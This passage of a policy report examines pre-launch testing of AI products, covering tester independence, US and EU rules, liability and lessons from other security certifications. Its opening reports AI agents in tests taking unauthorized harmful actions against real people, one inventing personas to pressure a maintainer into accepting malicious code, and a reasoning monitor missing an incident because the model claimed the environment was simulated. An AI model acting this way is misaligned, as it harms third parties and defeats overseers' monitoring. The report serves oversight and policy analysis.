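Anthropic has since added tests for this behavior. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

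AISI had its own incident in late July, described in its *Incident Report*. It had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI learned of the incident when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and it shut everything down within an hour of the alert.

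### Why a launch rule can come too late

These models endangered other people before anyone could buy them. To find out before launch what a model can do, testers have to run it with its safeguards off, when they know least about it. A launch rule would add more tests of this kind without making them safer. The rule also would not cover models that are never released. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026), like the model that broke into the Medicare portal.

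The tests therefore need their own rules. In an August letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Much of what the rules should require is already known. A company should isolate the test, confirm the isolation before starting, monitor the run with a system that can stop it, and promptly tell anyone whose systems the model enters. The October guidance from NIST and its partner agencies covers some of this, but it is voluntary.

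Monitoring can't rely on what the model writes. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the recorded incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. Another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too treated the claim that everything was simulated as true.

Strict isolation makes tests less realistic. An agent without internet access may seem less capable than it is, and an obviously artificial network makes it easier for the agent to recognize that it is being tested. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time and is building finer controls on what agents can reach. This seems a sensible compromise, since a test of hacking ability might sometimes need the open internet, but a test of whether an email assistant obeys planted instructions rarely does.

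Testing can also happen at regular intervals instead of before each launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside AI companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to examine companies, not single models, and to be repeatable whether or not a release is imminent.

### Who does the testing

A company's own testers can see everything and start early, but they work for the people who want to launch, and the company chooses what to publish. Outside testers bring other skills and have no product to defend, but a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason not to be too difficult. The company also usually decides what outside testers see and for how long. In 2025, METR, an outside tester, said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and that testing a model's abilities before deployment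 was not a sufficient way to manage risk by itself, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*.

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting a third kind of tester, who works inside the company but for another organization. In an early trial at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the testers could not reveal what OpenAI had removed from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

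On October 15, Anthropic announced better terms for METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees have company computers, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, needs approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

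A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each examines a particular question. Transluce, for example, looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Apollo has a team of six for four months. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, according to the terms quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

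| Tester | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Potentially everything | None | The company decides |
| Paid outside testers | Whatever the contract grants, often for a short time | Separate from the company, but may want repeat business | Depends on the contract |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, with three exclusions | Anthropic chose METR | No approval needed; METR can dispute redactions |
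| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI chose Apollo | Two reports, with redactions and limits on what staff have said |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that assessors would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors fall well short of this. Only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read internal messages. Von Arx thinks talking to employees is important because they can tell assessors what they have missed. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't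 be enough* (2026).

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is a little generous to AI companies, because a bank doesn't choose its examiners or negotiate what they may read, whereas Anthropic decided to let METR in. METR can still publish an unwelcome finding about Anthropic, which is a real improvement on earlier contracts.

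Resident assessors make sense for the few companies whose unreleased models can break into other people's systems. They would be too expensive for a small firm with an email assistant. That firm could use an ordinary outside tester, provided that someone other than the firm picks the tester and the firm can't keep a bad result secret.

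## Who can require a product to pass before launch

No public body in the United States or the European Union has to approve an ordinary AI assistant before people can use it. Governments do test some models before release, and a growing number of laws impose duties on AI companies. These arrangements differ in which products they cover, whether they apply before launch, what gets checked, and what happens to a company that fails.

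### Government tests in the United States

CAISI tests frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, under voluntary agreements with their developers. In May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

These evaluations concern national security, for example whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards. The results are meant to encourage voluntary improvements, and a company that dislikes a result can release the model anyway.

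On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that added a second voluntary process, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release, and then release it first to "trusted partners" it chooses with the government. The order expressly bars its own use to create a mandatory license. According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), the White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline but had not published it by September.

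### The export order against Anthropic

Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department used a much older power to restrict access to two models already on sale. On June 12 it told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. The government had heard of a jailbreak that was said to give Fable's users the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the tip came from Amazon. Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said other public models had similar weaknesses. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for its customers.

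The department let some US organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the order on June 30. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future ones, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reconsider, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

The government can therefore stop an AI product without any AI law. But export controls are a clumsy way to do it, because they regulate who may receive a technology and can't require that it be safe for those who do. Anthropic also had no published threshold to meet beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so almost any AI company could have received a similar order.

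### The White House accord

On September 29, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page White House accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

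The White House announced deadlines on December 3. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord covers training, so it applies to models like the one that broke into the Medicare portal, which a launch rule would miss. But each company chooses its own auditor, who assesses whether the company's controls operate as intended, so a company with poorly designed controls could pass. The accord also has no penalty for a company that fails or doesn't try.

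### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may still take action against a company that breaks a public promise, because it has authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. Advertising an assistant as private while knowing that strangers can read its users' mail could be deceptive. Even without a false claim, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

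In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Such investigations normally start after a product is on the market. They often end in a settlement in which the company accepts an order, sometimes for 20 years, and faces fines for violating it. This can make a company more careful with its next product, but the FTC doesn't test products before launch.

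### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of frontier models. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

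California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains, but they don't need anyone's approval to deploy it.

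According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Illinois will add an annual audit by an outside firm to check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, but the audit and most of the law's other duties start only in 2028.

These laws concern catastrophes. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes New York's definition, under which a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done something specific, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. An assistant that leaked 100,000 people's email after reading planted instructions would ordinarily fall outside the definition.

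The American law closest to a launch standard is a child safety law that California passed in September 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. Most of its duties apply from July 1, 2027. From then, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them and document how it has reduced those risks before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. From 2029, a new companion chatbot will also need a child safety audit before the public can first use it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) reports civil penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could therefore bring a penalty of up to $50 million, far above the fines in the frontier laws. But the law excludes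 customer service chatbots and certain workplace chatbots, and it doesn't cover email assistants because they aren't companions.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes its main security duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to change their behavior, for example by tampering with their training data or feeding them deceptive input. The company must complete a conformity assessment before it puts the system on the market, though for most listed uses it may do the assessment itself.

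These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to the listed uses and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design, which gives companies an incentive to launch early.

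Whether a product counts as high-risk depends more on whether its use is listed than on its technology. An assistant that screens job applications would count as high-risk, but the same assistant would not if it only summarized its user's mail and drafted replies.

Separate duties have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2, 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them adversarially, reduce "systemic" risks and protect the models from theft. Like the American laws, these duties concern the model. The new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent is broader in that it applies to systems of any size.

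### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) applies to ordinary hardware and software that connect to a device or a network, including phone and desktop apps and any servers the maker runs to make them work. It generally doesn't cover services that people use only through a website, so it could apply to an AI assistant's app but not to the same assistant used in a browser.

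From December 11, 2027, a company may not put a covered product on the EU market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must also design the product to protect users' data, and repair flaws without delay after the sale. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, and authorities can order a product off the market. Most makers will assess their own products. Some categories, including web browsers, face stricter checks. Browser makers need an outside assessment unless they follow an approved standard or hold a suitable certificate. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser seems to fall into this category.

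It is unclear how the ban applies to prompt injection. The industry knows that assistants sometimes obey planted instructions, so a literal reading of the ban might keep every assistant off the market. The act ties the requirement to the maker's risk assessment, so authorities will more likely apply it to specific routes of attack, such as the one Adversa AI found in Grok. Under the act, xAI could hardly have defended launching a new app with that flaw after Adversa had reported it.

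One duty has applied since September 11, 2026. Makers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must also report severe security incidents. A researcher's demonstration alone doesn't trigger the duty, so most of the prompt injections that researchers have published would not have required a report.

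European data protection law also requires a company to assess the risk before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. If the risk remains high despite the company's precautions, it must consult the regulator before it begins. An assistant that reads whole inboxes could well fall under this rule. But the company carries out the assessment itself, and if it wrongly rates the remaining risk as low, it never has to consult anyone. xAI made a similar mistake with Grok's image editor.

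### Purchasing rules

A buyer can demand a test without any new law. A hospital that wants an email assistant could announce that it will consider a product only if the version it will receive has passed the attack test in the sample standard. The seller may still launch an untested product, but the hospital won't buy it. The contract could also require the seller to fix any data leak within seven days or refund the price.

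A buyer that requires a product to pass a test can change what a company builds. If the human part of the test costs $40,000 and a contract brings in $200,000 in profit, the test is worth paying for. If ten hospitals accept the same result, the cost falls to $4,000 per contract. Smaller buyers benefit too, because the seller will usually offer everyone the version that passed. App stores have similar power, since they can refuse an app before the public sees it.

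The US government is an especially large customer. Levi and colleagues expect that companies that stay out of the voluntary testing process may find it harder to win federal contracts. The government can also use its buying power for other purposes. In March 2026, after tense talks with Anthropic about how the military could use its AI, the Pentagon labeled the company an unacceptable supply chain risk. The label could limit federal agencies' use of Anthropic's products, and the company sued. A purchasing rule with a published test leaves officials less room to punish a company over an unrelated dispute.

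Purchasing rules work best for buyers with enough bargaining power to set terms. They do less for people who download a free assistant without negotiating a contract, or for people who aren't buyers at all, such as the women whose photographs Grok edited.

### Liability

Liability law lets a company launch when it likes but makes it pay for some of the harm that follows, which gives it a reason to test beforehand. In the earlier example, a two-month delay would cost the firm $40 million and reduce the expected harm by $100 million, of which the firm would bear a fifth. It would wait only if its share rose above 40 percent. If the victims, who bear the other four fifths, could recover a fraction *x* of their losses from the firm, its share would be 0.2 + 0.8*x*. The threat of lawsuits would therefore make the firm wait if victims could recover more than a quarter of their losses.

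People harmed by an AI product often can't hold the company responsible. Some, like a victim of the Gemini calendar attack, would never notice the harm, and others, like Air Canada's customer, would have only a few hundred dollars at stake. It can also be hard to prove how a product failed when only its maker has the records.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some of these cases easier. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A binding launch standard would therefore also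 make it easier to win compensation.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the destruction of private data, but a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss isn't enough by itself for a claim. If planted instructions make an assistant delete someone's family photographs, the maker may have to pay for recovering them. If the instructions make it copy the person's whole inbox to a stranger, the victim has to rely on other law, mainly the right to compensation under data protection law.

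Two California laws from September 2026 set rules for AI auditors, including a requirement that they be independent. The laws don't require AI companies to be audited, but an audit can reduce a company's liability if its product causes harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Companies will buy superficial audits if these reduce liability as much as thorough ones.

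### The dispute over binding rules

The Trump administration argues that companies have strong reasons to police themselves and that heavier rules would help competing countries. Scott Kupor, vice chair of its AI task force, said that if the United States slowed down, its adversaries would keep going. But he also wants the government to be able to check companies' claims. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggests that outside auditors could report to corporate boards while officials keep the power to verify and enforce. He also points to existing product liability law.

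AI companies object less to testing than to what governments might do with the results. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request in June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he didn't want the government "picking the customers", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. This worry is reasonable when the criteria are secret, but less so when the test is published and any company can pass it.

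TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed Illinois's audits because private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". In Europe, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments delayed its requirements without fixing this (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). Both have a point when a law relies on words like "appropriate". An auditor has much less to judge when the requirement is specific, such as that a script must be unable to send mail without the user's approval.

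Supporters of binding rules say that companies should not assess their own products and that the public bears the consequences when companies get it wrong. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's auditing laws, said that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he warned of a few companies that "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). At the same event, state legislator Daniel Didech compared AI to cars and air travel, which governments made trustworthy without banning them.

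The dispute isn't simply between companies and governments, since Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law. The law probably adds little to their work, since on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit all three states' laws.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checking of AI, proposes something in between. Fathom (2026) argues that no legislature can write perfect rules for a technology that changes so quickly. It wants the law to set the required result, let competing licensed verifiers choose the methods, and revoke the licenses of verifiers whose work fails in practice. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, follows this approach for catastrophic risks. The draft it grew out of would have required audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according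 to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That draft would also have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how companies build models. By December 1, one of the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors was rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

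Voluntary testing has led to improvements, as when CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent led OpenAI to fix serious flaws within a day. But voluntary testing works less well for companies that don't want to take part. At the end of June, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models with the government. Voluntary testing also doesn't help a careful company whose competitors refuse to wait. The companies could agree among themselves to hold back, but plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that they coordinated to "pace" AI development. The case for binding rules is stronger because a law that applies to everyone avoids this antitrust risk, provided that the rules are measurable and limited to products that can do serious damage.

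### The untested email assistant

Suppose a startup rents a frontier model from a large developer and builds an email assistant on it. CAISI may already have tested the model's ability to hack, perhaps with the safeguards off. It would not have tested the startup's tools, permission limits or approval screen, which determine whether a stranger's email can make the assistant forward the inbox. The assistant could therefore leak the user's email even if the model is harmless by national security standards. A model that is dangerously good at hacking could also be part of a well-secured product.

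Nothing else in the United States requires a test of this product before launch. The startup didn't sign the White House accord, and it isn't a frontier developer under the state laws because it didn't train the model. In the EU, it will have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027 if it offers an app, but in most cases it will judge for itself whether the app complies.

CAISI evidently can test for this kind of flaw, since it found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent in 2025. It can't examine every startup's product, but it doesn't need to. Legislators could extend a law like the Cyber Resilience Act to services that people use in a browser, and require an outside test for any assistant that can read private data and send it elsewhere. Most AI products, such as a chatbot that only answers questions about a shop's opening hours, would not need this test.

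| Arrangement | Products covered | Acts before launch? | What is checked | If a company fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Frontier models from five developers | Yes, if the company agrees | National security risks | No penalty |
| Executive order of June 2 | Models the NSA designates | Yes, for up to 30 days, if the company agrees | Hacking ability | No penalty, but possibly fewer federal contracts |
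| White House accord | Six companies' models | Partly, since it covers training | Whether the company's own controls work | No penalty |
| Federal Trade Commission | Most consumer products | No | Unfair or deceptive practices | Investigation and a binding order |
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Partly, through published reports | Catastrophic risks; in Illinois also an audit from 2028 | Fines, up to $3 million in New York and Illinois |
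| California's companion chatbot law | Companion chatbots, mainly those open to children | Yes, from July 2027, with outside audits from 2029 | Risks to children | Penalties per affected child, and lawsuits |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses, such as recruitment | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, among other duties | Fines and removal from the market |
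| AI Act, general-purpose models | The most capable models, for the security duties | Partly | Systemic risks and protection of the model | Fines |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Apps and devices, but generally not websites | Yes, from December 2027 | Known exploitable flaws and secure design, mostly by the maker | Fines and removal from the market |
| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after December 9, 2026, including software | No | Whether a defect caused certain kinds of damage | Compensation |
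| Purchasing rules | Whatever the buyer wants to buy | They can | Whatever the buyer specifies | Lost sales |

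## What security rules have achieved in other industries, and what they cost

The laws closest to a launch standard for AI products are too new to have results, but other products have had security rules for longer. Four cases are useful: the UK's Cyber Essentials certificate, the UK law on connected consumer devices, the US review of medical devices, and the international Common Criteria certificate. The first two have the best data. In the other two, an outside body examines the product before sale, so they are more like a launch test.

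### Cyber Essentials

Since 2014, British organizations have been able to earn a Cyber Essentials certificate by putting five controls in place: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can use which accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an assessor reviews the organization's answers to a questionnaire. For the "Plus" version, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems. Both certificates expire after a year.

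*Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a study commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), cites insurance data from 2022 in which certified organizations made 80 percent fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* gives a later figure of 92 percent. The cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, cited the later figure in a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, as proof that the scheme works.

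Fewer claims among certified firms don't prove that certification works, because careful organizations may be more likely to get certified. Suppose that 1 percent of careful firms and 9 percent of careless ones make a claim each year, whether or not they are certified. If only careful firms get certified, and the uncertified firms are half careful and half careless, 5 percent of uncertified firms will make a claim, compared with 1 percent of certified firms. Certified firms will then make 80 percent fewer claims even though certification has prevented none. DSIT acknowledges that certified organizations may already be more inclined to take security seriously. Certified organizations rated their concern about attacks at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organizations that had never held a certificate.

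Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. In the survey, 35 percent of the scheme's users said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Suppose that without the certificate, these organizations would have made claims as often as uncertified ones. If the certificate had no effect, the certified group would claim at least 35 percent as often as the uncertified group, even if its other members never claimed. The gap could then be at most 65 percent, less than either reported figure. The assumption may be wrong, because firms with government contracts may already be more careful than most.

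In 2023, the wealth management firm St. James's Place began requiring its partner firms to hold the Cyber Essentials Plus certificate, and security incidents fell by about 80 percent, according to Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials*. Because the partners had to get certified, the fall is less likely to reflect more careful firms choosing to do so. But the figure is the company's own count, with no comparison group. Taken together, the evidence suggests that the controls prevent many common attacks, but it doesn't show how many.

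### The law on connected devices

In 2018 the UK government published a voluntary code of 13 security guidelines for smart devices, and ETSI turned it into a standard. The UK's AI code has followed the same path so far. For devices, Parliament made three of the guidelines compulsory from April 29, 2024. The government's guidance, *Regulations*, lists them: no universal or easily guessable default passwords, a published way to report security problems, and a published minimum period for security updates. Makers declare their own compliance. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, according to Which?'s *Big brands leaving customers in the dark about abandoning support*.

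The best data is on the second requirement. In *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) checked whether 491 makers of popular devices offered researchers a way to report flaws. The share that did rose from 9.7 percent in 2018 to 24.0 percent in 2023, 35.6 percent in 2024 and 40.5 percent in 2025. The jump in 2024 is consistent with the law having an effect, but over longer periods the pace hardly changed, at about 4.4 points a year from 2018 to 2022 and 4.5 from 2022 to 2025.

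Comparing countries doesn't show whether the British law caused the improvement either. Among makers of popular devices in British shops, the share with a reporting policy rose from 73 to 86 percent between 2024 and 2025. In the rest of Europe it rose from 61 to 77 percent, and in the United States, which had no comparable law, from 45 to 78 percent. Some of the American rise may come from a change in method, since the researchers counted 29 makers at Walmart in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Makers also sell the same devices in many countries, so the British law may have improved what American shops sell, and some of the new policies mention that law by name.

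Many makers did not comply with the law at first. Within days of the law taking effect, the consumer organization Which? looked for the update policies of 128 brands. Its *How long will your smart tech last?* reports that 59 percent had a compliant policy and 18 percent had an unclear one. Which? could find none for the rest. The law also doesn't set a minimum support period, so a brand that promised one year of updates could comply.

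In the year to March 2026, the regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), assessed more than 100 products and checked more than 200 reporting policies. It mostly helped companies correct their mistakes, and its list of formal enforcement actions from October 2025 to March 2026 includes none under this law.

The ban on default passwords is the requirement most likely to stop an attack, but default passwords may already have been rare. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026) cites a study that found documentation for 170 devices, only 4.7 percent of which came with a default password. It is unclear how much the law contributed to this low rate.

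### Medical devices and Common Criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had to review many medical devices before sale. For applications since March 29, 2023, makers must also show how they will secure devices with software that can connect to the internet. They must submit a list of software components and have processes for regular patches and urgent fixes to critical flaws, according to Blue Goat Cyber, a company that sells such services. JD Supra reports that the FDA allowed a grace period until October 1, 2023, and can now refuse incomplete applications.

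Of the four rules, this one is the closest to a legal launch standard, because a maker can't sell a device that fails review. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the flaws in devices reviewed before and after the change. Attacks on hospitals won't be much evidence of the rule's effect for some time, because hospitals keep older devices for years.

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. The maker states what its product is supposed to protect and supplies evidence. A private laboratory evaluates the product, and a national body oversees it, as *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains. More than thirty countries recognize the certificates, and US agencies need certified products for national security systems.

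Evaluations find flaws, which makers then fix. But in 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that nobody had measured the US scheme's effectiveness. GAO's *Information Assurance* also reports that agencies had trouble finding evaluated products that met their needs. Evaluation took so long that sometimes only older versions of a product were certified, according to Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006).

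*SoK* (2026), a review by an experienced evaluator, lists several serious flaws that researchers found in products certified at high levels. In one example, researchers defeated a certified device for entering card PINs by cutting a small hole in the casing and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. Uncertified products may be worse, so such flaws don't prove that certification is useless. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist and prominent critic, said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that the evaluations had some benefit but were "not cost-effective".

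A certificate can also be accurate and still mislead buyers. Windows 2000 received one in 2002 under requirements that assumed its users were not hostile. That assumption did not hold for computers connected to the internet.

### What separated protection from paperwork

| Rule | What it requires | Who checks | What happens later | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | Five controls | An assessor, who also runs tests for Plus | Annual renewal | Fewer insurance claims, partly through selection |
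| UK device law | A password ban and two published statements | The maker, with checks by the regulator | The maker must keep to the rules while it sells the product | More published policies |
| Medical-device review | A component list, plans and processes | The FDA, before sale | Regular patches and urgent fixes | None published |
| Common Criteria | Requirements that depend on the product | A private laboratory and a national body | The certificate covers one version | Some flaws fixed, others missed |

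With only four cases, nobody can isolate the feature that made a rule work. Some explanations fit better than others, though.

Cyber Essentials has the best results and a short list of concrete requirements. The evaluation also surveyed 53 organizations certified to ISO 27001, a broad standard for managing security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42 percent said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls, so an organization can evidently have a certified security process and still lack some basic controls.

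But a short list isn't enough. The Cyber Essentials controls change the computers themselves, while two of the device law's three requirements call for a published statement, which doesn't secure anything until somebody acts on it. Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, had a reporting policy but answered only 11 percent of reports within the time its reporting platform recommends, according to Panesar and colleagues. Tefal's product manuals gave a web address for reporting flaws, but the address no longer worked.

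The case for outside checks is weaker than one might expect. Common Criteria has the most elaborate checks of the four and still missed serious flaws, while the basic Cyber Essentials certificate rests mainly on an organization's own answers. The insurance figures don't separate basic from Plus certificates, so they can't show what the extra testing adds. Outside checks probably help when they test what matters for security, but if the requirements are wrong, a certificate is useless even when it accurately reports that they were met.

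Security duties that continue after sale make sense because attackers keep looking for flaws. Cyber Essentials requires certified organizations to keep installing updates. A Common Criteria certificate, however, can discourage updates, because a patched product is no longer the exact version the laboratory evaluated. The evidence doesn't show how much these continuing duties contribute to security.

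It also matters whether companies lose business when they fail to meet a standard. Contracts led many organizations to adopt Cyber Essentials. In 2025, the British retailers Currys, John Lewis and Argos sold popular devices only from makers with a reporting policy, while 60 percent of the makers on Amazon's British site had one. A retailer can refuse to stock a product while a regulator is still gathering evidence.

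### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI products change much more often than medical devices or smart cards. *SoK* lists AI among the products that are hard to evaluate under Common Criteria, because an evaluation covers one configuration at one time. The FDA's draft *Select Updates for the Premarket Cybersecurity Guidance* separated changes that may affect security from those that are unlikely to. That distinction works for the ordinary code in an email assistant, where a new font can't unlock the sending tool, but it works badly for the model, because retraining it to write friendlier letters could also make it more likely to follow planted instructions. The sample standard therefore requires repeating the automated tests after every change.

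One model may also be inside thousands of products. A startup that rents a model can't repair it, and a successful attack on one product may work on many others. Certified products have had a similar problem. ROCA, a flaw that *SoK* lists, was in a software library from the chipmaker Infineon. It affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards and the security chips in many computers. Estonia had to renew the certificates on its cards, whereas an AI developer that runs the model on its own servers can update it for every product at once.

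The largest difference is that the older rules mostly deal with problems that have a known fix. An organization can remove a particular weakness by installing a patch or changing a password, but prompt injection has no such fix. DSIT cites a 2015 study in which the Cyber Essentials controls mitigated 99 percent of the internet-based vulnerabilities tested. That success is a good argument for requiring permission limits on AI products, which are also ordinary controls, but it gives little reason to expect similar results from a rule about how a model behaves.

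### Delay, cost and competition

Critics often object that tests before launch keep useful products from people. This happened under Common Criteria, partly because of a staff shortage. The GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) warned that a falling number of validators, who review the laboratories' work, might slow certification.

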